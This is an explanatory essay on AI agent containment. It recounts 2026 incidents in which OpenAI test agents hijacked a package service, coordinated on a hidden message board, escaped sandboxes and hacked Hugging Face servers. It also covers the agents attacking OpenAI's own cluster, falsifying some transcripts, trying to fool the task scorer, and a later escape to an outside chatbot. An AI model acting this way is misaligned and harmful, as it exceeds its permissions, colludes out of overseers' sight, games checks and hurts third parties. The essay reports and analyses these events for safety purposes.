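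On June 26, agents taking a hacking test called ExploitGym gained administrator rights over the package service. The next day, a security tool alerted OpenAI to a scan of its internal network. Staff traced the scan to ExploitGym and saw that agents were using the service as a message board and as a way into other systems. The on-call staff still advised that the run did not need to be stopped. OpenAI gives no reason, but a network scan may not have looked alarming in a test of hacking skills.

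### July 5 to 7: the repair

The agents used the package service so heavily that it crashed late on July 4. While restoring it, OpenAI's staff found an unauthorized account and other signs that somebody had taken administrator control. They took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and built a new copy. They also removed the shared credential from new tasks, blocked the flaw that had given agents administrator rights, and reported that flaw to JFrog. Rebuilding the service happened to erase the message board. Hacking tests resumed on July 7.

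The new copy went online at 01:16 UTC on July 6. Agents reached the internet through it at 00:06 on July 8, less than 47 hours later.

OpenAI had treated the compromise as a set of flaws in one program. Its repair closed the known flaws but left the package service connected to both the agents and the internet, and the agents by then had weeks of practice at misusing it. Staff had known since June 27 that agents were using the service as a way into other systems. That was a reason to question whether it should stay connected to both, even though nobody could have known on July 6 which flaw the agents would find next.

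### July 8 to 13: the Hugging Face intrusion

On July 8, agents set up a new message board in the repaired service. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, give the most detailed account of what followed. Wijk and Cotra work at METR and Greenblatt at Redwood Research, both AI safety organizations. They found that roughly 1,200 agents used the board and sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files by July 13. About 95 percent of them ran on a research model that OpenAI never planned to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

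OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but as Wijk and colleagues understand it, Artifactory isn't designed to keep its users from communicating. The board let agents do things that probably none could have done alone. Some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances at their task, because the results would help the others.

One layer of the boundary, outbound network filtering, worked for a time after the layer beneath it failed. On July 9, two agents separately gained full control of the virtual machines that hosted their sandboxes. OpenAI's network controls blocked the second agent when it tried to connect to the internet directly, but it then got out through the package service, using the exception OpenAI had made for packages.

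On July 10, an agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials that were exposed on the internet, and shared them on the board. Over the next three days, agents combined such credentials with previously unknown flaws in Hugging Face's software. They ran their own code on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. In less than 13 hours, they went from a foothold on one server to administrator-level access across several groups of servers. About 700 agents took part.

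In *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*, Nolan (2026) reported further cases in September involving outside sites other than Hugging Face and a German wiki.

### July 19 to 21: detection and disclosure

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16. The next day, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI did not yet know that its own agents were responsible.

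The discovery followed from an alert at 12:03 UTC on July 19, when a security tool detected unusual activity by accounts connected to the package service. The activity came from agents in other test runs, which were attacking OpenAI's own research systems. Staff began stopping the tests at 17:37, about five and a half hours later. In the meantime, agents had escaped from a container through a publicly known flaw in the Linux kernel and gained administrator control of a research cluster. They had also read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the security tool's sensors.

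On July 20, investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had saved outside OpenAI. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials after its own break-in, and OpenAI disclosed its involvement the next day. The alert came eight days after agents first ran code on Hugging Face's servers and 54 days after agents first reached the internet through the package service. The discovery might have taken even longer if the agents had left OpenAI's own systems alone.

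### The first rebuild

This time OpenAI removed the package service from the research environment. It required all the agents' code to run in small virtual machines and at first blocked every outgoing connection. By July 25, it had also stopped training and using the research model responsible for most of the attack.

The new design assumes that agents may take over any single task, service or machine, including through unknown flaws. The riskiest work therefore runs behind two separate sets of network controls, one at the sandbox and one at the cluster. OpenAI bars agents doing this work from reaching the internet, even indirectly, although some can read stored copies of web pages. It gave other research tasks permission to fetch live pages on a case-by-case basis.

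On August 18, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed that the company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its newest models intended for release. OpenAI used the time to strengthen its research environments and test them with simulated attacks, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that this was the first time OpenAI had paused any part of its AI development over safety concerns. OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were not a reaction to Hugging Face alone, because it also had early evidence that its unreleased Astra model might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in OpenAI's safety rules.

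OpenAI also expanded its monitoring. Its automated monitors read a model's reasoning and actions. They already covered many training runs and most of the coding agents its employees used, but not the tests that led to the break-in. OpenAI made these monitors mandatory for all training and testing in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. Small detectors examine the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to slower, more thorough automated investigators.

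This monitoring uses roughly 20 percent as much computing as the models it monitors. A fixed computing budget therefore supports only about 83 percent (1/1.2) as much agent work as it would without monitoring. The computing needed for monitoring grows with the amount of work the agents do, whereas a firewall rule needs about the same amount however busy they are.

The monitors were supposed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. For the most serious alerts, staff had to pause the activity unless they could establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm was false. OpenAI wanted to automate this step too, and told members of Congress in a letter that it was building automated shutdown, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Building 'Automated Shutdown' Capabilities For AI Tools, Letter To Lawmakers Says*.

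On September 1, less than three weeks before the next incident, Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reported researchers' warning that better security controls alone would not prevent similar incidents as agents became more capable.

### September 20: an alert in minutes, a stop in hours

The agent in the September incident ran on another research model, which was still in training. Its harmless task was to work out who had written a blog post. 机器之心's *OpenAI又停训了* (2026) describes how the agent first used the search tool OpenAI had provided, then tried to reach ordinary search engines, and finally tested whether it could reach the internet at all. It found a gap in the network filtering and used it to ask an outside chatbot questions. OpenAI had trusted this filtering because it had rebuilt and attacked its own network controls only weeks before.

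The monitoring worked well this time. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) reports that an alert came about 12 minutes after the agent's first successful question, and that an employee acknowledged it three minutes later. The run should then have stopped automatically, but it did not, and staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert, five times the 30 minutes OpenAI's rule allowed. According to 机器之心, the team was confused about whether the run had already stopped.

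The time an agent has outside its boundary is the sum of two delays,

T = time until the alert + time from the alert to the stop.

In July, detection took more than 11 days, counted from the agents' return to the internet on July 8, and stopping the agents took about five and a half hours. In September, detection took 12 minutes and stopping them took about two and a half hours. Detection was more than 1,000 times faster, while stopping the agents was only about twice as fast. Two incidents are too few to measure an improvement precisely, but they show that the first rebuild had helped mainly with detection.

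The detection also had gaps. Investigators found earlier attempts to get out by the same kind of route, and the monitors had underrated the seriousness of some of them. Another monitoring system, meant to detect this type of traffic, did not cover this training environment.

OpenAI again paused training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, and decided never to resume training the model involved. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, concluded that the upgrades made after the Hugging Face attack had been insufficient. This agent had consulted a chatbot, and did much less damage than the agents in July, which had taken over another company's servers.

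### The second rebuild

After the first rebuild, OpenAI's research environment still had internet connections, which its engineers tried to restrict. The second rebuild cut the live connection. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* states that frontier training now runs without live internet access and that the pause lasted until October 1. Before and after that date, OpenAI's strongest models have attacked the new environment to test it. According to OpenAI, they got out of virtual machines, found new paths to the internet, and found ways to communicate between tasks that should have been isolated.

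Cutting the connection, the most dangerous part of this boundary, comes close to the total isolation that Lampson thought impractical in 1973. OpenAI could do it only because the agents inside were not yet doing work for anyone, and a developer can bring much of what a model needs for training into an offline environment. The same solution would not suit most of OpenAI's customers, who want agents that can read current web pages and use outside services.

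OpenAI also replaced the mechanism that had failed in September. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that a job now stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, and that OpenAI can halt a research job's model output within 35 seconds of an order. OpenAI's news page, *Safety*, lists the November 9 announcement of Control Room, a system for tracking and stopping AI workloads.

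Thirty-five seconds is about 250 times faster than two and a half hours, but the time starts when somebody, or some program, gives the order. If the alert and its acknowledgment took as long as they did in September, the agent would still have

12 + 3 + 0.6 ≈ 16 minutes

outside. An automatic order would save the three minutes in the middle. Almost all of the remaining time would then be the time it takes to notice the agent, so further improvement has to come from the monitors, or from a boundary that agents get through less often.

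OpenAI also changed what it expects of itself before a training run. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which it published during the second pause, calls for structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI's stated ideal is the safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk like those used in other safety-critical industries, though it admits that such arguments are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

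### Two accounts of the causes

OpenAI published its technical report on August 26, the same day that Wijk and colleagues published theirs. The reports are 37 and 91 pages long, respectively, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). They agree on much of what happened, including the importance of impossible tasks.

ExploitGym asks agents to attack a program through one particular flaw, and in some of the tasks the flaw cannot be exploited. None of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. These made up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents were therefore about

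(0.93 / 198) ÷ (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

times as likely to discuss a given unsolved task as one that a model had solved before. Agents that could solve their task in the intended way had little reason to look for a way out.

The accounts differ on what the agents wanted from Hugging Face. OpenAI mainly describes a search for solutions to the tasks, while Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents were more interested in how the automatic scorer worked. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had found a way to produce the correct answers without doing the tasks, but they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained them. They hoped that records on Hugging Face would reveal how to fool it. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check this, so the attack could not have raised any scores, as OpenAI also acknowledges.

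Blocking access to the solutions would have mostly prevented the problem if the agents were looking for solutions, but if they wanted to understand the scorer, they had a reason to explore almost any system that might hold information about it.

A second disagreement is about whether the agents altered the records of what they did. OpenAI says none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. Wijk and colleagues found falsified results in at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts they reviewed, or about 7 percent. The falsifications were small, obvious tests, and the agents' preparations for them were still visible. The two accounts may refer to different logs. But if agents can alter any record a monitor relies on, the monitor needs its own boundary to protect that record.

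The agents' own restraint provided little protection. Wijk and colleagues report that, of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 percent joined in, and that agents did so despite realizing it was outside their task. OpenAI quotes several agents that recognized the attack as wrong and refused to take part.

### Who can confirm the missed warnings?

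By OpenAI's account, its staff had three warnings before the break-in. A team noticed the message board in late May, responders saw it again on June 27, and the July 4 crash exposed the compromised service. If OpenAI had stopped the tests on June 27, it would have done so two weeks before agents first ran code on Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI concedes that it should have responded sooner to some of the early signals, and it has since set clearer rules for when staff must escalate concerns and who can stop a run.

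The independent report can't confirm or correct this part of the account. OpenAI limited the investigation to June 26 through July 13. The May events, the effectiveness of the safeguards and OpenAI's response were out of scope. Nearly all the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues reviewed dated from July 7 or later.

The investigation had other limits. The three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices, and the company could remove non-public information from their report, although they say they disclosed every removal that was important to their conclusions. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. The transcripts were so long that they had to leave much of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They did not catch it lying but weren't confident that they would have noticed if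 it had.

Wijk and colleagues praised OpenAI for sharing so much and thought the arrangement set a good precedent. A commenter on the report's post on the forum LessWrong, *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, criticized OpenAI for imposing very restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted investigators to have the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board has after an accident. The criticism is strongest on the missed warnings, because they show whether OpenAI's staff can be relied on to act when a boundary fails, and only OpenAI has described them.

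### Would the production safeguards have stopped it?

OpenAI replies that the July tests did not represent its products, because it had switched off or left out safeguards that protect customers. Filters that block dangerous hacking requests would have flagged the test. When OpenAI repeated ExploitGym with the instructions and surrounding software from its products, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure fell more than 100-fold in some experiments. An automatic reviewer, similar in purpose to the one in Claude Code, would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the runs OpenAI checked. OpenAI's newer monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

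This is a fair reply to anyone who takes the incident as a measure of how OpenAI's products behave. It also fits what Wijk and colleagues thought likely but didn't test, that the filters would have blocked many of the agents' actions. But OpenAI ran these checks after the event, when it had already improved its monitors' ability to recognize exactly this behavior, so the monitors' performance on the July records is a poor guide to how they would do against something new. The monitors running in September caught the next agent quickly, which is better evidence, but they had underrated some of the earlier attempts.

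Even a hundredfold reduction leaves a problem when there are many agents. If 6 percent of 20,000 agents would otherwise try to get around their restrictions, the reduction cuts the number from 1,200 to 12. Twelve agents would find it harder to organize a large attack, but a single agent started the message board in July, and one agent was enough to reach the chatbot in September.

Like AISI, OpenAI had turned off the filters to measure its models' full hacking ability. That reason doesn't apply to monitoring, which doesn't have to interfere with the agent. OpenAI already had the monitors but had not extended them to the tests in which its models were trying to break into software.

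Nor does flagging an action stop it, as the alerts of June 27 and September 20 showed.

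## Rules that tie protection to capability

Written rules, like the ones OpenAI adopted for its staff after the missed warnings, are also a control layer. They can't block a connection, but they determine which boundaries people build, how much access people give an agent, and when people must review those decisions. A fixed rule sets the same limits however capable the agent is, while a moving rule requires more protection once a model reaches a certain level of ability.

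### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is a fixed rule meant to limit the damage from prompt injection. Meta took the name from a similar policy for Chromium. The rule concerns three properties that an agent may have during a session:

- A: it processes input that may be untrustworthy.
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change things or communicate with the outside world.

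An agent that works without supervision should have at most two of them.

Meta's example is an email assistant that summarizes new messages, searches old ones and sends replies. It has all three properties, so an attacker can email it hidden instructions to collect the user's private messages and forward them. Removing any one property stops the attack. Without A, the assistant reads only messages from trusted senders. Without B, it works in a test environment with no real inbox, so it is safe but can't help with the user's real email. Without C, it reads everything but can send messages only to trusted recipients or after the user approves the draft.

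Each choice makes the agent less useful. Meta's travel assistant has to ask before making any reservation. Its research assistant can browse freely, but without the user's logged-in accounts. Its coding agent can change production systems but reads only material filtered by author. An agent can avoid some of this loss by changing its properties partway through a session. For example, it might browse the web first, then permanently lose the ability to communicate before it opens private data. Meta still expects strong demand for agents that don't fit the rule, such as ones that work in the background, where asking a person for approval is disruptive or ineffective.

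The rule does not rely on the model to recognize an attack, so it should stay effective longer than a filter that must recognize attacks. But it is based on the permissions an agent has been given, and a capable agent may acquire more. In July, OpenAI's agents began without internet access or credentials for Hugging Face and obtained both. Developers can also misjudge which properties an agent has. Anthropic thought Cowork's allowlist had restricted outside communication, but the agent could still reach an attacker's account on a permitted service. The rule also does not cover an agent that causes harm without an attacker. Meta lists agent mistakes and excessive privileges among the problems the rule does not solve, and recommends using it to supplement least privilege.

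### Containment and authorization

Least privilege is hard to apply to an agent if permissions cover whole systems. The assistant that canceled a stranger's gym reservation had permission to use the booking system, which didn't check who owned a reservation. CoSAI quotes the assistant's own record of testing this gap on the first person on the waiting list.

CoSAI classifies this as a failure of authorization. Containment determines which systems an agent can reach, while authorization determines what the agent may do there and on whose behalf. CoSAI wants each request checked against four things, and allowed only if

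(principal, action, resource, condition) ∈ policy.

The principal is the person or program responsible for the request. In the gym's case, the agent could cancel a reservation (the action), but nothing limited that permission to its user's own reservations (the resource).

Agents also start other agents and give them part of the work. CoSAI recommends that authority never grow along such a chain. If the user has authority A₀, the first agent A₁, and so on, then

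A₀ ⊇ A₁ ⊇ … ⊇ Aₙ.

An agent that only looks up class times would then be unable to cancel anything, even if the agent that started it could. Java's stack check had a similar aim, but most developers who used it granted every permission to avoid the work. Detailed authorization for agents could fail the same way unless the tools make it easy.

A correct ownership check doesn't get weaker as agents improve, but a missing one becomes more dangerous because agents are more likely to find it. A customer using the gym's app would probably never have noticed the missing check, but the agent came across it while trying to book a class. CoSAI therefore recommends treating an agent as a possible insider threat because of its access and skills, without assuming anything about its intentions.

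### Capability thresholds

Moving rules usually take the form of capability thresholds. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* describes the basic idea. A company decides in advance which levels of risk matter, commits to specific protections for each, and is prepared to pause development or deployment if they are not in place. If c is a model's capability, Tₖ a threshold and Pₖ the protection assigned to it, the rule is

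if c ≥ Tₖ, continue only with Pₖ in place.

A rule that ties protection to capability can keep the same wording for years while the protection it requires increases. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds several other features that company policies share, including tests designed not to underestimate a model's capabilities, a schedule for those tests, internal and external oversight, and a procedure for updating the policy.

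OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two capability thresholds, High and Critical. When a model reaches High, OpenAI must sufficiently reduce the risk before deploying it. When a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must also sufficiently reduce the risk during development. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects them, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions.

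Anthropic has moved away from this structure. According to CoSAI, the company rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026 and replaced its list of thresholds for separate kinds of risk with a Frontier Safety Roadmap. One goal, with a target date of January 2027, is a largely automatic system that detects most sophisticated cyberattacks carried out with Claude. Others are to restrict outgoing connections to an allowlist and to prevent systems from being accidentally exposed to the internet. Unlike a threshold, a target date doesn't delay the next step until the protection is ready, so a new model may arrive first.

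### Astra and the Critical level

OpenAI first applied its highest threshold, Critical, in August 2026. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on August 7, announced that the company could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, a model it was still developing. A model reaches that level if it can either find unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems and write working exploits for them without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal.

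OpenAI had reached this conclusion the night before, after several days of tests. Before it was sure, it paused all internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, including isolated test environments and restricted network access. It also began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent. On August 18, OpenAI still had a significant number of workloads on hold and was moving safety research into the new environments first.

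OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating on September 1. Astra had scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits for known flaws. It might have seen those flaws in its training data, so OpenAI built another test from 20 serious V8 flaws made public more recently. On that test, Astra gained control far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and also used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led assessments, it built a full attack chain against a hardened browser and gained administrator rights on a hardened operating system.

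By then OpenAI considered the safeguards sufficient for release. In tests of attempts to trick the models into giving forbidden help with hacking, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for Sol. OpenAI had also run tests with traps modeled on the Hugging Face incident. Without its production safeguards, Sol tried to access the surrounding infrastructure in 56 percent of these tests, while Astra never did.

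OpenAI restarted its large training run on August 28, three weeks after the first announcement. Work on the protections had begun earlier, in late July, when OpenAI started rebuilding its research environment after discovering the Hugging Face break-in. The protections were still incomplete on September 20, when an agent running on a different research model found the gap in OpenAI's network filtering. The threshold had forced OpenAI to stop and strengthen its control layer, but people still had to judge whether the layer was strong enough, and they misjudged it for the research environment.

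### A review before each stage

In November, OpenAI described a broader system in which protections depend on how people use the model as well as on its capability. According to 日本時事新聞, the model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before each new stage. If the evidence is insufficient, OpenAI may stop training or cancel a release.

| Stage | Where the model works | Main protections |
| --- | --- | --- |
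| Research | An isolated environment | Isolation and monitoring |
| Internal use | Employees' real work, with access to the internet, company chat and source code | Alignment, classifiers and monitoring |
| Public release | A wide range of users and tasks | Alignment, classifiers and later investigation |

OpenAI holds that alignment, which means training a model to behave as its developers intend, can't yet be relied on alone to prevent harm during research. It gives three reasons for strictly isolating models at that stage: they haven't finished their safety training, research can involve very large groups of agents (10,000 in one mathematics project), and nobody looks at most of the actions individually.

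The external boundary therefore gets looser as a model approaches release, and safety depends more on the model's own behavior. OpenAI calls the move to internal use a large change in risk. Before that move, the company tests whether the model tries to get around restrictions and replays records of real coding work to see how it tends to act. These tests matter more than they would if the sandbox stayed in place, because a model that behaves well only while isolated could end up in an environment with far fewer hard limits.

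### Safety cases

A review needs a standard of evidence, and OpenAI wants to work toward using safety cases. Its early guidelines, published in September, cover technical safeguards, operating practices and the investigation of incidents in which models misbehave. A safety case must show why a particular model, in its environment and with its protections, is safe enough to continue, whereas a threshold is only a test of whether a model has reached a certain level. Making that case could in principle expose an outdated assumption that a list of required controls would miss, such as the belief that a package service only delivers packages.

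Westover (2026), writing for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argues in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* that nobody yet knows how to make a convincing case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. In Westover's view, reviewers would have to rely on unprincipled judgment while under pressure to let development continue, and companies might carry on as before with the reviewers' approval. Westover compares safety-case-based pacing to braking only near the edge of a cliff, when the brakes may be weaker than expected.

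The cliff objection applies mainly to rules that block deployment. OpenAI's proposal applies before training continues, so it slows development earlier, though still only when somebody judges the danger to be close. The objection about judgment is harder to answer. OpenAI's staff thought the repaired package service was good enough to resume tests on July 7, and a written safety case might have contained the same mistake, though it would at least have given reviewers the assumption to question. Westover concedes that risk assessment helps decide how fast to go, but also sees a risk that safety cases could hold up development for too long.

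### Anthropic's delay

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects a general halt to AI development as infeasible and undesirable but argues for slowing down enough to proceed safely. Amodei, who heads Anthropic, announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and largest phase of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. According to the passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Anthropic had decided that the next generation required a higher standard of security and alignment than it had at the time. The company wanted to protect the model's weights better, and no incident had prompted the decision.

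After training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days before using it for research meant to make future models more capable. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Amodei considers this a small first step toward a speed limit on models improving their successors. Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first.

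Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates the effects with the AI Futures Project's model. The pretraining delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, or about 5 to 7 percent of the delay's length, because other research continues during it. Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The 14-day wait has a larger effect if Anthropic maintains it while AI takes over AI research. In that case, it postpones full automation of that research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days would postpone them by about 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months, respectively. These estimates are medians of very wide distributions.

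The delay also gives Anthropic's engineers six more weeks to improve the control layer's security before the new model exists, even if dangerous capabilities arrive almost on schedule. That is enough time to install updates, close connections and test a sandbox, but not to design a new boundary. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the pause was real, since Anthropic might have just finished pretraining other models and been about to use its computers for later phases of training anyway. Another replied that a false claim this public would invite a whistleblower. Outsiders can't yet check either view.

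### Whether the warning comes in time

Thresholds can fail because tests are late or too easy. Astra scored perfectly on ExploitBench, so the test could no longer distinguish it from a more capable model, and AISI's hardest range was solved soon after it was built. OpenAI partly addressed this problem by imposing stricter controls when it could not rule out Critical ability, 25 days before it confirmed the rating.

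A warning is useful only if it leaves enough time to build the protection. Suppose the protection takes L months to build and the capability, measured by the length of task a model can complete, doubles every d months. To have the protection ready at threshold T, the company must start when its models reach

T / 2^(L/d).

At AISI's doubling time of 4.7 months, work on a protection that takes one month has to begin when models reach about 86 percent of the threshold. Work on one that takes five years, as Site Isolation did, has to begin at about one seven-thousandth of the threshold, when the models would seem harmless. The trend may not last that long, but the calculation shows why thresholds suit protections that a company can put in place within weeks. OpenAI first treated a model as High in hacking in February, about six months before it could no longer rule out Critical.

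A threshold may also apply to the wrong activity. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models behind the Hugging Face break-in, had a High rating from OpenAI. OpenAI's framework required safeguards during development only at Critical, so the rating did not trigger stronger containment for the tests the agents escaped from. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) had warned a year and a half earlier that testing before release does nothing to catch a model that misbehaves during training or internal use. OpenAI has since required monitoring for models at Sol's level and above, and acknowledges that it needs an approach that goes beyond the current framework.

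### Rules that companies write for themselves

Companies can also loosen their own rules. Fortune (2025) reported in April that OpenAI would now consider releasing a model with critical risk if a rival had already released a similar one. The Decoder described the change as letting OpenAI adjust its requirements when another company releases a high-risk model.

Lowering the standard after a rival's release makes some sense for misuse, since withholding a second dangerous model prevents less harm once a first is available to everyone. It makes no sense for containment in research environments, because a rival's release doesn't make OpenAI's own sandbox stronger. Some critics doubt even the best voluntary standards. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, considers Anthropic's "woefully inadequate" and thinks the company's progress pushes others to race too.

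Both companies have responded by bringing in outside evaluators. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) announces that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire will examine its models, safeguards and monitoring on site, under agreed procedures for disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, and Amodei wants the law to require every frontier company to give them roughly the access an employee has. Such evaluators could check whether a pause is real or whether a warning went unanswered. The investigators of the Hugging Face incident could not do this because their scope was limited.

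The companies also ask for binding rules. OpenAI supports mandatory national regulation based on capability. It also supports California bills on independent safety assessments and standards for AI auditors. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* argues for adopting agreed safeguards now and strengthening them as capabilities grow. Amodei would let the government block internal training as well as releases. Lifland agrees but expects disputes over such decisions because the science of risk assessment is immature.

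Some legal requirements already exist. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to show how its practices fit California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The framework applies to models the company has released, and it covers internal use only in some cases, where the risk comes from a model getting around oversight.

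## What the cases share, and the signs of an outgrown boundary

Eight of the boundaries described so far had to be redesigned or replaced. The table shows what their designers assumed, when the first warning came and how long the owners took to act.

| Boundary | Original assumption | What changed | First warning | Time until redesign | What replaced it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Java's Security Manager | Programmers can check every sensitive operation | The library grew to more than 1,000 checks | Applet attacks in August 2012 | About 6 years until Oracle removed applets | Containers, virtual machines, operating system sandboxes |
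| Windows UAC | Restricted and privileged programs can share an account | Some programs could skip the prompt, and bypasses became public | Bypasses soon after Vista's release | Almost 20 years | Administrator Protection, off by default |
| Single-process browser | Pages won't exploit flaws in the browser | Such flaws proved common and cheap to use | Frequent code-execution flaws | 15 years from Mosaic to Chromium | A sandboxed rendering engine |
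| Chromium's shared rendering process | The rendering engine can keep sites apart | Sites held more private data, then Spectre appeared | A cross-site leak before the first beta in 2008 | About 10 years | Site Isolation |
| QEMU virtual machine | Experts need a long time to search its code | An AI agent got out in about 12 hours | Device flaws in 2007 | About 11 years at Amazon; others still use it | Firecracker |
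| Claude Code's approval prompts | Developers read each request | Users approved about 93 percent | Fatigue within weeks of launch | Months | A sandbox, then an automatic reviewer |
| AISI's cyber tests | Written limits and training keep agents on target | Models became more capable | Unusual data traffic on July 28, 2026 | About 2 months | Restricted internet access and live monitoring |
| OpenAI's package service | The service only delivers packages | Agents found flaws in it and shared them | A message board in late May 2026 | About 2 months, then 2 more for a second rebuild | Small virtual machines without live internet |

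seL4 is missing because nobody has had to replace it.

The owners of the agent systems reacted much faster than the owners of the older ones, partly because they didn't have millions of existing web pages or Windows programs to keep working. OpenAI was still too slow, and its agents broke into Hugging Face about six weeks after staff first noticed the message board.

In most of the cases, developers also stopped relying on fine judgments made close to the untrusted program and chose a cruder separation further away from it. Java's maintainers left the job to the operating system, Chrome's engineers gave each site its own process, Microsoft used a separate account, and OpenAI cut the connection. Anthropic's automatic reviewer is an exception, since it replaced a person's judgment with a model's.

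These cases are well known because something went wrong, which limits what anyone can learn from them about warning signs. The value of a sign depends on the ratio

P(sign | outgrown boundary) / P(sign | sound boundary).

The table helps estimate only the top of this fraction, which is how often outgrown boundaries show a sign. If nine in ten outgrown boundaries show a sign and eight in ten sound ones do too, the ratio is about 1.1 and the sign is nearly useless. Nobody has collected cases of sound boundaries, so the best substitute for that data is to ask how each sign could appear when nothing is wrong.

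### Exceptions and repeated repairs

Exceptions multiply when useful work needs something the boundary forbids. Java let signed applets out of the sandbox, and its library ended up with more than 1,200 methods that had to assert their own permission. Agents create the same pressure because people keep finding new uses for them. Anthropic describes sandboxing as safe but high-maintenance, since somebody has to configure it for each new capability.

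Allowlist entries, standing approvals and services that hold credentials are easy to count, but the count can also rise for a good reason. An administrator who replaces one broad permission with twenty narrow ones makes the boundary tighter. A short list can also be unsafe, as when Cowork's files leaked through a single entry on one. Counting the functions an agent can reach through its exceptions is a better measure, though it takes more work.

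Repeated repairs to the same component suggest that it is being used for the wrong purpose. OpenAI rebuilt its package service on July 6, and agents got through the new copy in less than 47 hours. Five of the nine flaws in Administrator Protection came from one old part of UAC.

The false alarm here is that people search where somebody has just found something. Clark, Frei and colleagues (2010), in *Familiarity Breeds Contempt*, suggest several reasons why a second flaw may quickly follow a first. It may be of a similar kind, the tools built for the first search may make the next one easier, or the news may attract other attackers. An owner can partly correct for this by comparing

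(component's share of repairs) / (component's share of searching).

Suppose half of all repairs are in one component. If that component also got half of the searching for flaws, the ratio of its share of repairs to its share of searching is 1, and there is nothing to explain. If it got only a tenth of the searching, the ratio is 5, which is a good reason to look at its design. With AI tools, owners can measure their own searching in computing time, but they can't measure anybody else's.

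### Disowned boundaries and flaws that no patch removes

Microsoft decided that UAC was not a security boundary, and 81 bypass techniques accumulated in a public collection. It is easy to check whether the owner of a boundary has committed to fixing bypasses, and the age of the oldest known bypass that still works shows how the owner's policy works in practice.

A disclaimer can also be sensible. Microsoft also says that ordinary Windows Server containers are not a security boundary, but it directs customers who need one to a stronger kind of container. A disclaimer is a sign of an outgrown boundary when people keep relying on that boundary and have nothing stronger behind it.

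Spectre is the clearest case of a flaw that no patch could remove, since none of the browser makers' workarounds made a shared process safe again. Foreshadow and VMScape were also processor flaws, but hypervisor developers could clear or separate the shared hardware, so the virtual machine remained an effective boundary.

A boundary is outgrown when its owner can't restore the broken assumption without unacceptable drawbacks. Engineers can measure how much each workaround slows the system and count the new variants of the problem that appear afterward. If both keep rising, the workarounds are probably addressing the wrong problem.

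### The cost of a full break

XBOW's full attack on Chrome took six days. The company thinks a team would once have needed months. The effort an attack requires can also fall from one model to the next. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of two Claude models on flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine that Mozilla had already fixed. Opus 4.6 produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits when the experiment was repeated.

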